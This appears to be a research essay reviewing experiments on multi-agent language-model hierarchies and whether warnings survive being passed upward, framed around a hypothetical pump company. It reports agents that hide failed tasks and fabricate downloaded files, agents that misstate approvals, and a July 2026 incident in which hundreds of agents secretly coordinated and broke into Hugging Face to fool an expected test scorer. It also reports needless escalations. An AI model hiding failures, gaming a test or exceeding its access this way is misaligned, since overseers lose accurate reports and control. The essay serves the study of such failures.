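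### Copies with different jobs

Companies often give copies of a model different roles, hoping to get different opinions. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to those differences when the copies work together. In most of their panels, all the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. In each of five rounds, the agents gave a score and their reasons, then received an updated account of the work and the discussion. The researchers ran every panel ten times with different random choices.

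They measured conformity (the agents' scores move closer together), polarization (the average score moves toward one end of the scale), and inertia (the average changes less from one round to the next). In most settings, the variance among the agents' scores fell to about half its initial value or less. The average moved toward an extreme by as much as half a point in some cases, and its last change was less than about a fifth the size of its first. The different roles had therefore produced some variety at the start, but discussion removed much of it.

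People who discuss a problem also tend to converge, which helps if they converge on the right answer. Ganesh and colleagues therefore looked for harm from convergence in three applications.

In the programming task, one agent wrote code and four others reviewed its security, correctness, efficiency and readability. A separate program scanned the code for known security flaws. Working together reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to 50%. But in code that the reviewers considered ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds, including one that lets an attacker redirect users to another website. The overall rate does not show these increases. Similarly, a chief executive might see fewer reporting errors overall while one type of defect went unreported more often.

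In the hiring task, four evaluators rated 8,000 invented résumés, made from 200 job applications in 40 versions each that suggested different genders and ethnicities. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one evaluator to favor stereotypical candidates. The other evaluators adopted the bias and kept it after the researchers withdrew the instruction. The bias may have persisted partly because the evaluators' earlier ratings and reasons stayed in the shared discussion. A dissenting reporter could also influence such a group, but the experiment tested only the spread of a bad opinion.

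In the peer-review task, three reviewers with different outlooks assessed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The gap between the average scores of different research fields widened over the rounds, and all the models tended to favor the same fields. This is weaker evidence of harm than the coding and hiring results because the task had no independent measure of which papers deserved higher scores.

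Ganesh and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they repeated the process with new random choices, the scores and code changed, but the same problems appeared. Using several models didn't remove the problems either, though the mixing was limited. The description of the coding and peer-review tests implies that the reviewers in each panel still shared one model, while the programmer or the author used another. Every evaluator used a different model only in the hiring test, and the bias still spread there.

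### How much mixing helps

Tieman and Markou offer more encouraging evidence. They collected about 190,000 responses to open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how similar the models' writing was. Compression saves space by reusing repeated patterns, so two responses that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than two that don't. They then scrambled the order of the characters and measured again to remove the similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

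On this measure, the least similar pairs had about half the excess shared error of the most similar ones. When similarity was measured by the meaning of the responses, the excess was almost the same for the most similar pairs (0.141) and the least similar (0.139). A company that chose its second model because its answers differed in meaning from the first model's might therefore see no reduction in shared errors.

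After adjustment for accuracy and meaning, the link between writing patterns and shared error was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216, but it had the same sign in all ten sets of questions. Tieman and Markou compared existing models in pairs and didn't test whether mixed teams of models made fewer mistakes.

In other experiments, the benefit depended on which agents the researchers combined. McDonnell and colleagues found that adding another type of classifier improved safety on the network data, where it disagreed with the others, but not on hospital records, where its answers resembled theirs. Rao and Callison-Burch found no significant gain over the best single grader when they pooled the graders' verdicts. Sending only Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy over the best single grader by at most 2.7 points with the cheaper models.

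These findings are compatible because the researchers set different standards. Ganesh and colleagues tested whether mixing models eliminated a problem, while Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether it reduced joint failure and found that it did. The agents in the side-by-side tests also couldn't influence one another, while the panels talked for five rounds. Nagaraj and Lee's model of agents that defer to their peers predicts that such contact can create shared errors even among different models.

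A second model is most likely to help the pump company if it is at least as capable as the first and works from the engineer's original note, as any useful second channel does.

### Facts that a report leaves out

A model that correctly answers the test question "Could a cracked housing burst?" may still leave the danger out of a summary, because drafting a report first requires choosing what to mention. Bhardwaj and colleagues' disclaimer task comes closest to measuring such omissions, since a missing disclaimer counted as a failure, but the published correlations combine its results with those of arithmetic and other checks. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured similarity in scores rather than in language.

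Researchers could measure shared omissions by giving two models the same notes, listing the facts in advance and recording which ones each draft leaves out. But a single correlation, ρ, over all the facts could be misleading. If half the facts are trivial and half are serious, and each model independently drops 90% of the trivial ones and 10% of the serious ones, 41% of all facts would be missing from both drafts. The models' overall omission rates would predict only 25%, so ρ would be 0.64. Yet both drafts would miss only 1% of the serious facts, the same as for two independent reporters who each drop 10% of them. A test for the pump company should therefore calculate ρ for serious warnings separately.

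## Experiments with language models that pass reports upward

When one model drafts the reports at every level, each copy above the first rewrites text already shaped by the same tendencies. Researchers have studied parts of this process using chains of paraphrases and translations, simulated offices, and agents that report on failed tasks. The models often dropped expressions of doubt or hid failures, but the results varied greatly with the instructions, the forms the agents had to fill in, and the choice of model.

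### Fifty paraphrases in a row

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts and six models. Depending on the experiment, each copy was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

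To find out how much the starting text still mattered at the end, the researchers fitted a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score.

When s is close to 0, texts end with nearly the same score regardless of where they started. The researchers call the score that texts move toward an attractor. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.25 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. An alarming note that starts at −0.6 ends at 0.15, and a cheerful memo that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.45. The gap between them shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3, and only a text that starts at 0.4 keeps its score.

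Perez and colleagues found that as models repeatedly passed text along, its toxicity and length drifted toward particular levels. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were looser. Scores after many steps often differed significantly from scores after one, so a company that checks the tone of a single draft may miss drift that appears only when drafts build on one another.

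The pump company has four layers rather than 50, and its managers condense reports rather than paraphrase them. A model may also prefer a negative tone. Perez and colleagues cite Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), who found that a language model, like people, often favored negative information over positive when passing stories on. A model with that bias might keep the cracked housings in a report and drop the good news.

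### One translator or two

That experiment used one model per chain, but Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) also tested two-model chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models from Meta (Llama) and Mistral translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. To measure what survived, they split each result into individual facts and had a third model check these against the original.

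One of their examples begins with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips (four translations), the slabs had only damaged the car. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion. The early change softened the story, but the later ones made it more dramatic, so the text did not drift steadily toward reassurance.

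Texts lost facts faster in Thai than in French, and Mistral lost them faster than Llama. When the researchers picked one of the two models at random for each translation, accuracy in French declined at an average rate of 0.007, the same as for Mistral alone and faster than the 0.004 for Llama alone. In Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, so in both languages replacing Mistral with Llama would have helped more than mixing the two.

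This is unsurprising, since a different model can't restore facts that have already been lost. The result is weaker evidence about shared bias, because there is no obvious reason for translation errors to favor good news. Mohamed and colleagues also found that more restrictive prompts and less random word choice reduced the distortion, although neither prevented it.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a more basic objection to such experiments. It reviews 576 simulations of social behavior and argues that researchers often build the result into the design, for instance by telling agents only to paraphrase a message. It also reports that several well-known effects, including the decay of messages in the telephone game, disappeared or reversed when five experiments were repeated under stricter rules, which call for varied agents with memories and neutral instructions.

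The objection concerns claims about human society, where identical agents that only paraphrase are unrealistic. A same-model hierarchy, however, does consist of identical drafters that rephrase what they receive. In another finding, six recent models that read the instructions for these simulations correctly identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. This matters for companies too, because a model that recognizes a test of message-passing may take more care than it would with an ordinary monthly report.

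### How an inclination became an approval

A simulated office resembles the pump company more closely than a chain of translations does. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from LMU Munich, Microsoft and Notre Dame, simulates several offices. In one, a customer wants an 18% discount. At a meeting, a finance manager is personally inclined to grant it, based on the numbers, and says so. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked the committee.

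Six agents handle the request over two rounds. A deal agent summarizes the meeting transcript, which no other agent sees. Three more agents work from earlier documents to update the customer database, revise the sales forecast and draft an email to the customer. A sales agent then sends the email, edits it or holds it back, without seeing the database record. The sixth agent handles approval requests for the committee but acts only when somebody asks.

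Ma and colleagues ran this office 150 times, using ten models under five sets of conditions. A separate model judged each document and had to quote the passage that supported its verdict. The table shows the share of assessed documents with each kind of error in the first round.

| Error | Deal summary | Customer database | Forecast | Email draft | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the manager's tentativeness | 94% | 55% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
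| Misstated whether anyone had decided | 2% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| Misstated what the discount covered | 0% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The models passed on the details of the discount almost perfectly, but not how tentative it was. Nearly every opening summary omitted that the manager was only expressing an inclination, though very few described the discount as decided. That claim usually first appeared one step later, in the customer database, where none of the status field's four options could record that one manager liked the idea and the committee knew nothing about it.

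In 50 runs, the database and the deal summary disagreed when an agent had to combine them. The agent chose the version closer to a commitment 41 times and the more cautious version nine times. It never pointed out the contradiction, although the correct information was usually available. In 89% of all runs, at least one document stated that approval was missing or that nobody had requested it.

In one run that Ma and colleagues present in detail, the sales agent recognized that the discount lacked approval but later sent an email presenting it as approved. Of the 150 runs, 38 ended with an email that misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or received a request. The agents emailed the customer in only about 100 runs, so more than a third of those emails contained such a misstatement.

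A document misstated the discount's status during the handoffs in 96 runs, and in 60 of those the agents later corrected the error or held the email back. The sales agent's decision whether to send accounted for 35 of the 60. This is some evidence against the fear that copies of a model will simply let one another's mistakes through, since one model probably filled all the evaluated roles in each run. Ma and colleagues state that this was the case in two of their other offices. They don't say so for the discount office, but its design of ten models under five conditions implies it.

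All ten models produced at least one wrong email, with rates from 1 in 15 for Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2. Because the discount started out unapproved, the set-up left little room for errors in the cautious direction, but some still occurred. In one run, the committee's agent approved the discount, but a summary two steps later still stated that nobody had contacted the committee, which led to a duplicate request.

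The models dropped qualifications from the reports, and whether that does harm depends on the claim being qualified. If the engineer writes that a cracked housing could burst and a model drops "could", the warning gets stronger. But when the plant manager writes that the other housings look sound although nobody has tested them, omitting the caveat makes a guess read as a reassurance.

### Forms, rules and a repair

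When Ma and colleagues added four database fields for details of the approval, wrong emails rose from 9 in 30 runs to 12, and the agents consulted the committee's agent least often of any condition. The researchers suspect that the agents took the filled-in fields as proof that someone had carried out a review. When agents had to prefer the more cautious version of conflicting documents, wrong emails fell to 5 in 30 runs, and the agents sent as many emails as before. These differences are only a few runs each and could be due to chance, but the cautious rule would be easy for the pump company to try.

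When contact with the committee was compulsory, there were 7 wrong emails in 30 runs. The committee's agent nearly always answered, but the other agents didn't necessarily update the documents they had already written to match the answer. Similarly, if an engineer persuades the vice president to stop shipments, next month's summary could still fail to reflect that decision if it draws on last month's.

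To repair the workflow, one AI agent diagnosed a failed run, another made a change and a third reviewed it. The new version strengthened the sales agent's check before sending an email, so that the agent would not describe unfinished steps as complete. In 20 new runs, the agent sent all 20 emails, and three were wrong.

The researchers deliberately selected ten failures and ten successes for the audit before the repair, so its 10 failures in 20 runs are not a fair baseline for the retest. The retest also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the discount experiment. The related model GPT-5.6 Terra had sent 2 wrong emails in 15 runs without the repair, about the same rate as in the retest. The retest therefore shows that the repaired office works fairly well with one model, but not how much the repair contributed.

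The three remaining errors all occurred because the agents had no single, dated record of the decision to check the summary, the database and the email against, so an old summary could override a newer approval. At the pump company, such a record might hold the engineer's recommendation in her own words until someone with authority accepts or rejects it. Every layer's draft would have to link to the record.

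### A manager who can send work back

Companies might also hope to improve the reports that reach the top by letting superiors reject weak drafts. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested this with teams of language-model agents that wrote reports on 43 laptops from product data and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The manager could only comment in one version, while in the other it could order a colleague to redo the work up to twice per report.

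Teams whose managers could only comment wrote slightly better reports than teams whose managers had more authority. A panel of five models rated the first group's reports more useful (4.72 compared with 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, p = 0.009) and clearer (p = 0.030). The two groups were equally accurate about the laptops' specifications. The second group's reports were not longer, but they contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and took about 50% more computation.

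The writer's first draft was equally good in both kinds of team, so the loss seems to have come from revision. Each order to revise was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. Agachan and colleagues suggest that authority helps when a manager can check the work but does harm when the manager can only give feedback. Their experiment supports the claim about harm better than the claim about benefit, because the manager had few ways to check the analysis and nearly all the checkable facts were correct from the start.

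In the discount office, summaries dropped a person's doubts, whereas here revision added doubts the writer had not originally expressed. In both cases, the stated certainty changed although nobody had learned anything new. If the division head keeps sending back the plant manager's draft because it sounds alarming, a model may end up writing that some housings "could potentially" have a problem. Asking for the number of cracked housings and a photograph would give the model new evidence to use in its revision.

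Results from these teams can't show how copies of one model affect one another, because the researchers filled each role at random from a pool of up to five models. The teams also reported on laptops rather than on problems in their own organization. The differences in quality were small, and the same five models that wrote the reports also judged them.

### Agents that hide their own failures

An agent at the bottom can mislead even an attentive superior by concealing that it never did the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents running on 11 models with 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. Nobody asked the agents to lie or threatened them with a penalty. The researchers counted a failure as hidden if the final report gave an answer without mentioning the obstacle or the real source of the information, so an agent could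 count as deceptive without intending to deceive.

| Obstacle | Average share of failures hidden | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | 63% | 28% | 98% |
| The file lacks the needed information | 76% | 55% | 90% |
| The file won't open, but a similar one will | 54% | 3% | 90% |
| The agent has no tool to download the file | 72% | 30% | 98% |
| The file to download does not exist | 61% | 0% | 83% |

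When the file did not exist, some agents also wrote a fake one and presented it as the download, in 45% of cases on average. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch. If so, a model can hide bad news even though it has no career to protect, which weakens Dwarkesh Patel's case for a firm of copies.

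All 11 models hid failures in the four kinds of task where the file existed. The test could only detect hidden failures, so this result doesn't establish that the models' errors lean the same way. No task let an agent succeed and then report a failure, so an agent that always claimed to have failed would have earned a perfect score.

The models differed in how often they hid a failure, but none consistently reported its failures. Llama 3.1 almost never passed off a similar file as the right one, yet it hid 98% of failures when it had no download tool. GPT-5 reported every missing file but hid 63% of its failures to open a file. These models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's developer had trained it specifically against deception, and Guo and colleagues think this explains why it reported every missing file.

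High rates of hiding failures also limit how much a second model can help. If two models each hide 76% of failures, at least 52% of failures must be hidden by both, however different the models are. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be 58%. A company would gain much more from a model that hides 10% of failures than from adding a second model that hides 76%, even if the second model hides different ones.

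Guo and colleagues reduced hidden failures in three of the models from 64–83% to 25–50% by telling them not to guess and to report anything unusual. Dropping the requirement to answer in a set format also reduced hidden failures, from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek's model.

Downs's remedy was to use forms that are hard to slant, but a form's format can itself lead a model to report something false. If a form requires the number of cracked housings, a model that can't open the inspection file may invent a number. The discount office's status field caused a similar problem because none of its options was accurate. A form for model-drafted reports should therefore include a "not known" option and a field for the source of each figure.

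### When the superior already has an answer

In the offices described so far, no superior pushed for a particular conclusion. Ma and colleagues tested a case where one might, using a simulated 47-minute payment system outage. The company's own software change had caused the outage, but a colleague blamed an outside vendor. A reviewer could consult the logs before writing the official account. The researchers changed only who made the false claim.

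Two of 120 official accounts blamed the vendor when the claim came from an intern, compared with 24 of 120 when it came from a vice president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that this control, rather than the title, explained the difference, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The reviewers wrote something they had privately judged to be false in only 3 of 480 runs. Instead, they looked at less evidence when the vice president made the claim. Across the experiment, reviewers who opened at least one relevant record blamed the vendor in fewer than 1% of cases, while those who opened none did so in 88%. The instructions gave reviewers reasons not to open restricted records, since doing so used up time, was visible to management and, under the powerful vice president, added to their career risk.

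A copy of the model that never opens the inspection records has no hidden knowledge to reveal later, unlike the Chinese officials who falsified their harvest figures. Requiring the model to read the records before it writes would be a better safeguard than asking it to report its existing beliefs honestly.

The choice of model mattered here too. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor under the vice president's influence, while Grok 4.20 did so in 8 of 12 runs. A mixed hierarchy that included one of those four would have had at least one drafter likely to check, and a hierarchy made up entirely of copies of that model would have had such a drafter at every layer.

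### The nearest thing to a direct test

In another of Ma and colleagues' offices, bad news passes up a short chain of agents, and they state explicitly that every agent runs on the same model. A coordinator picks one of three reviewers to examine a $180,000-a-year software contract, then summarizes the review for an approval officer, who sees only that summary. The contract contains three terms that violate company policy. The least obvious lets the supplier's subcontractors handle data in any country, and only the legal reviewer can read the policy that forbids this.

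Most of the damage occurred before the summary stage. Under deadline pressure, the coordinator bypassed the legal reviewer in 149 of 240 runs, usually in favor of a generalist that offered a quick answer. The legal reviewer caught the hidden problem in 84% of its reviews, compared with 35% for the generalist.

The summaries conveyed risk better than the worry about a shared drafter would suggest. The reviewer missed the hidden problem or caught only part of it in 165 runs. The summary still carried some sign of risk in 126 of them, and the approval officer stopped the contract in another 33. Only 6 of the 240 runs ended with the warning lost and the contract approved. But the officer learned who had done the review in only 9 runs, because the summary form had no space for a name. Similarly, a chief executive who reads that "the plant has inspected the housings" would not know whether an engineer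 or an accountant had inspected them.

This result is encouraging but limited. The chain had only two handoffs, and the signs of risk may have concerned the contract's more obvious faults. Ma and colleagues also did not measure how strongly the summaries worded the warnings, so they may have been much softer by the time the officer read them.

None of these experiments directly tests the central claim that using one model to draft reports at every level makes an organization miss warnings it would otherwise have received. Such a test would send the same bad news through a same-model hierarchy and a mixed one and compare what arrives. The contract experiment did not give the same contract to a mixed team. Mohamed and colleagues compared one model with two, but on translations. Agachan and colleagues used mixed teams without same-model teams for comparison.

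## Evidence on whether one copy dissents when the others do not

When copies of one model draft every report in an organization, a dissenting view can be lost if no copy raises it, or if one copy raises it and the next summary leaves it out. If the copies raise 90% of warnings and the next summary omits 90% of those, only 9% of all warnings remain.

Researchers have studied the second problem more closely than the first. The best evidence on the first comes from a set of workplace decisions, a game with elections, and a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents joined a break-in.

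### Whether copies of one model disagree

Copies of one model can reach different conclusions about the same case. In Ma and colleagues' simulated payment outage, reviewers running on Grok 4.20 gave in to the vice president's account in most runs but not all.

Those runs show variety among copies because each one used the same case. If a model instead reports half of 100 different warnings, that rate is consistent with two possibilities. Each copy might have an independent 50% chance of reporting each warning, in which case four copies that had all read the original notes would together miss only about 6 of the 100. Or every copy might report the same 50 warnings and miss the same 50, so four copies would catch no more than one.

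Copies disagree more when they have different jobs. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains 2,400 workplace requests based on reports of aviation accidents, emergencies and similar events. An agent must comply with each request, refuse it, or escalate the decision to a higher authority. In one arrangement, three specialist agents each made a recommendation, and a fourth agent then decided. One specialist considered policy, one looked for hidden harm, and one asked whether the decision needed outside oversight. The results are listed by model, so all four agents apparently used the same one.

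The specialists disagreed in 27% of cases when they ran on a small Llama model and in 84% when they ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, far more than the worry about a shared drafter would suggest. But the specialists had instructions to look for different problems. The pump company's four managers all have the same job of condensing the report from below, so their copies would be less likely to disagree.

### A manager who never lost an election

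*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would replace a manager. In its Hierarchical Game, five agents play 20 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and is split equally among the agents, so a contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.32 to its contributor. The manager sees who contributed what and can punish or reward individuals. Every five rounds, the agents elect a manager after campaign speeches and private offers. The current manager can run again and vote for itself.

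The researchers used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. When all five agents came from the same model family, the first elected manager kept the position in all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager lost 4 of 48 elections.

The paper describes the same-model managers as staying in power indefinitely, but a 20-round game includes only a few elections. The difference between the groups could also be luck. If same-model groups replaced their managers at the mixed groups' rate of 8.3%, there would be about a 10% chance of no change in 27 elections. In all four changes, Claude and Grok replaced each other as manager, so the results may reflect those two models more than the effect of mixing models in general.

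The count of 27 is hard to reconcile with the published design, which lists more than 50 same-model set-ups with elected managers. Running each several times should have produced hundreds of elections.

Seyedin and colleagues report that copies of one model spread their votes over several candidates instead of voting as a bloc. The manager won because the opposition was split. With five voters, a manager that votes for itself and attracts one other vote beats three challengers with one vote each. The manager can therefore win under this voting rule even when the copies disagree, so their votes are more informative than the outcome.

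The game also contained no defect for anyone to report. Most groups with a manager cooperated well, so keeping one may be sensible under those conditions.

### Agents that joined a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

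About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the same unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the investigators can't rule out that a few ran on other models. The agents had different tasks and computing budgets.

The other 500 should not be counted as dissenters. Wijk and colleagues found 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, a count that evidently covers a shorter period than the 700. More than 90% of the 533 quickly joined, so at most about 50 held back or were slow. At least one agent declined to join after concluding that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious.

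That refusal did not stop the others. The investigators' timeline does not record any agent alerting a person, though the investigators could have missed an alert in more than a thousand very long transcripts. Agents had misused the same internal system in June and early July, and OpenAI began a security investigation then only after their heavy traffic caused an outage. Unlike employees who expose corporate fraud, these agents had no jobs to lose, yet nearly all of them joined in. They were also completing test tasks rather than writing reports, so the incident is only indirect evidence about how a copy would behave as the pump company's division head.

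Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine whether this training explains the behavior, but if it does, post-training had given every copy the same reason to go along.

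Factors other than shared weights could also have caused this. Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete as instructed, and all of them could read the same messages. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack. They account for about 10% of the main set of transcripts from agents that used the board but only about 5% of the attackers, so they may have been less willing to join or running at other times.

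The agents also shared a serious mistake. After reading a paper about the test, they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and days of discussion spread this belief instead of correcting it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check. The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers and could have received full marks by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the check they expected.

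### A model reporting on its own copies

The investigators then faced a version of the shared-drafter problem themselves, because they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read and summarize the transcripts, and some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers worry that the summaries made the agents' deception look more innocent, and their coordination more impressive, than they really were. They did not catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

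They had no parallel analysis by another company's model, so the charitable tone may be a habit many models share. They also think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no person could have read so much in six days. They could open the original transcripts and check some of the claims, which a chief executive who receives only the last of four summaries can't do.

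### How one instruction can move every copy

Even if copies behave differently from run to run, one change can shift all of them together. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* with a chain of five agents that choose a patient's treatment. The second agent recommends the correct plan from clinical guidelines. The third plays a senior clinician with strong biases and recommends a wrong plan. The fourth checks for procedural errors such as allergies, and the fifth writes the final decision.

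In ten runs, the last two agents knew nothing about the clinician's standing, and the final decision was correct every time. In ten more, they were told in their instructions that the clinician was highly experienced but that authorities may be wrong, and the final decision was wrong every time. The correct plan was available in all 20 runs. The fourth agent's narrow job gave it little room to object on clinical grounds, but the fifth agent's job did not limit it in this way.

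A similar jump occurred in The Hierarchical Game. Grok agents contributed something to the pool in 4.5% of their turns when they could not communicate. This rose to 95% when a short passage in the instructions gave them permission to send messages.

An example with invented rates shows how such a shift could affect warnings. Suppose four copies all read the engineer's original note, and each independently insists on her recommendation with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one insists is 0.76. If head office then instructs all four to keep reports brief and constructive, and this cuts each copy's probability to 0.03, the chance falls to 0.11, even though the copies are still independent of one another.

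An instruction that head office sends to every drafter would still affect a mixed hierarchy, though different models might react to it differently. A mixed hierarchy is better protected against retraining. If a new version of one vendor's model became equally reluctant and only one of the four managers used that vendor, the chance that somebody insists would fall from 0.76 to 0.67. In a same-model hierarchy, it would fall to 0.11.

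The influence can also come from the person making a request. Sheshanarayana and Magar wrote each of their 600 basic scenarios in four versions with the same facts and the same right answer. One version was neutral, and the others added urgency, an appeal to authority or pressure to conform. Adding more copies made the decisions more sensitive to pressure. On average, a single agent made the same decision in all four versions of 84% of the scenarios, while the teams of specialists did so in 73%.

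### When the summary follows the majority

If one copy does raise a warning, whether the warning gets any further depends on the agent that combines the reports. Several experiments suggest that this agent tends to side with the larger group.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues had ten agents judge a false news story. Seven gathered information from popular outlets, where the story was spreading under trusted names, and three checked specialist sources, which carried the correction. The agents discussed the story for five rounds. A summary agent, told to summarize the evidence and decide, then gave a verdict.

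The summary agent endorsed the false story in 6 of 10 runs. In nine of the runs, most of the agents' judgments had favored the story, so the summary agent resisted the majority a few times. There was no comparison in which the misled agents were a minority, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from their number and how much from the famous names they cited.

In a second experiment, a moderator had to choose between two fixes for an overheating phone. Seven agents favored one fix and three favored the other. When the moderator initially favored the right fix and the seven favored the wrong one, it switched to the wrong fix in all four runs. When it initially favored the wrong fix and the seven favored the right one, it switched to the right fix in three of four runs. Following the majority is reasonable if the majority is usually right, but that is less certain when its members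 are copies that share a blind spot.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), Zhu, Gu and colleagues studied six systems in which AI agents play medical specialists and try to agree on an answer. They used an AI auditor to look for ten kinds of failure in 14,400 cases. One was the suppression of a correct minority view, where at least one agent gave the right answer, most of the others gave a wrong one, and the final step kept the wrong answer.

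The auditor found this in 5.11% of cases. For example, an agent acting as a radiologist correctly saw that a patient's brain ventricles were enlarged, but two others read them as normal, and the summary repeated their reading. Zhu and colleagues had doctors check 400 of the auditor's judgments, covering all ten kinds of failure. The doctors rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings and identified 6 failures among the 200 negative ones, so the 5.11% figure is approximate.

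The 5% rate is a share of all 14,400 cases, including many in which nobody was wrong or everybody was, so it isn't the chance that a correct dissenter loses. Finding how often a summary drops a correct minority view would require dividing by the number of cases in which such a view appeared.

The rate also rose from just under 4% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Repeated discussion may reduce dissent, or only the harder or more disputed cases may have reached those rounds. Either way, more discussion did not solve the problem. In 98% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view in discussion instead of looking at the evidence again.

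A dissenting comment sometimes changed the course of the discussion. In a case about whether a medical procedure was safe to perform in a helicopter, one reviewer did this by pointing out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two serious errors, which was a specific reason that the others could check.

### When one voice counts for too much

In *DiscernBench*, when one specialist recommended escalating and the other two did not, the deciding agent often sided with that specialist. It did so in 69.8% of such cases with a Mistral model, 56.6% with Qwen 2.5 32B and 44.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

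Adding specialists increased unnecessary escalations. On average over eight models, a single agent escalated 3.8% of the requests that it should have handled by complying or refusing. The rate rose to 15.8% when one specialist considered policy, harm and oversight together before the decision, and to 28.3% with three separate specialists. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 59% with a single agent to 55% with the three specialists.

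This many false alarms can hide the true ones. Suppose the pump company produces 1,000 reports a month, of which 10 need the chief executive's attention. At the single agent's error rate, about 38 of the others would also reach her, compared with 280 at the specialists' rate. Someone would then have to shorten the list, and if another copy of the model does it, the engineer's warning could again be left out.

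These results conflict less than they seem to. In the news and medical studies, the minority had to win an argument about what was true. An agent that calls for escalation is only asking for someone else to look, and a deciding agent can grant that without working out who is right. The specialists also had separate subjects. If only one of the three was responsible for oversight, the other two not asking for it was weak evidence that it wasn't needed. Sheshanarayana and Magar warn that the pattern may result from their design, in which every specialist was looking for a reason not to comply. Nobody has yet given a deciding agent the same disputed warning both as a claim about what is true and as a call to escalate.

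If the explanation is right, the engineer's recommendation to stop shipments until someone has checked the remaining housings may be more likely to stay in the reports than her claim that the cracks are dangerous. A drafting model can pass on a request for a check even if it would not call the cracks dangerous. But the plant manager's draft has to include the recommendation first, and in the original example that draft left it out.

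The choice of model could matter more than the wording. Some models in the same test gave no special weight to escalation. A small Qwen model followed a lone recommendation to refuse in 89.6% of cases. The smallest Llama model followed a lone recommendation to comply in 80.5%, so it usually sided with the one specialist who had found no problem over the two who had.

A simple majority vote among the three specialists would have reduced unnecessary escalations for most of the models, but it would also have discarded every lone call to escalate, including the correct ones. Removing the oversight specialist had a less drastic effect and left the other two able to object. With Microsoft's Phi-4 model, it cut unnecessary escalations from 41.9% to 22.7% and raised accuracy from 60% to 67%.
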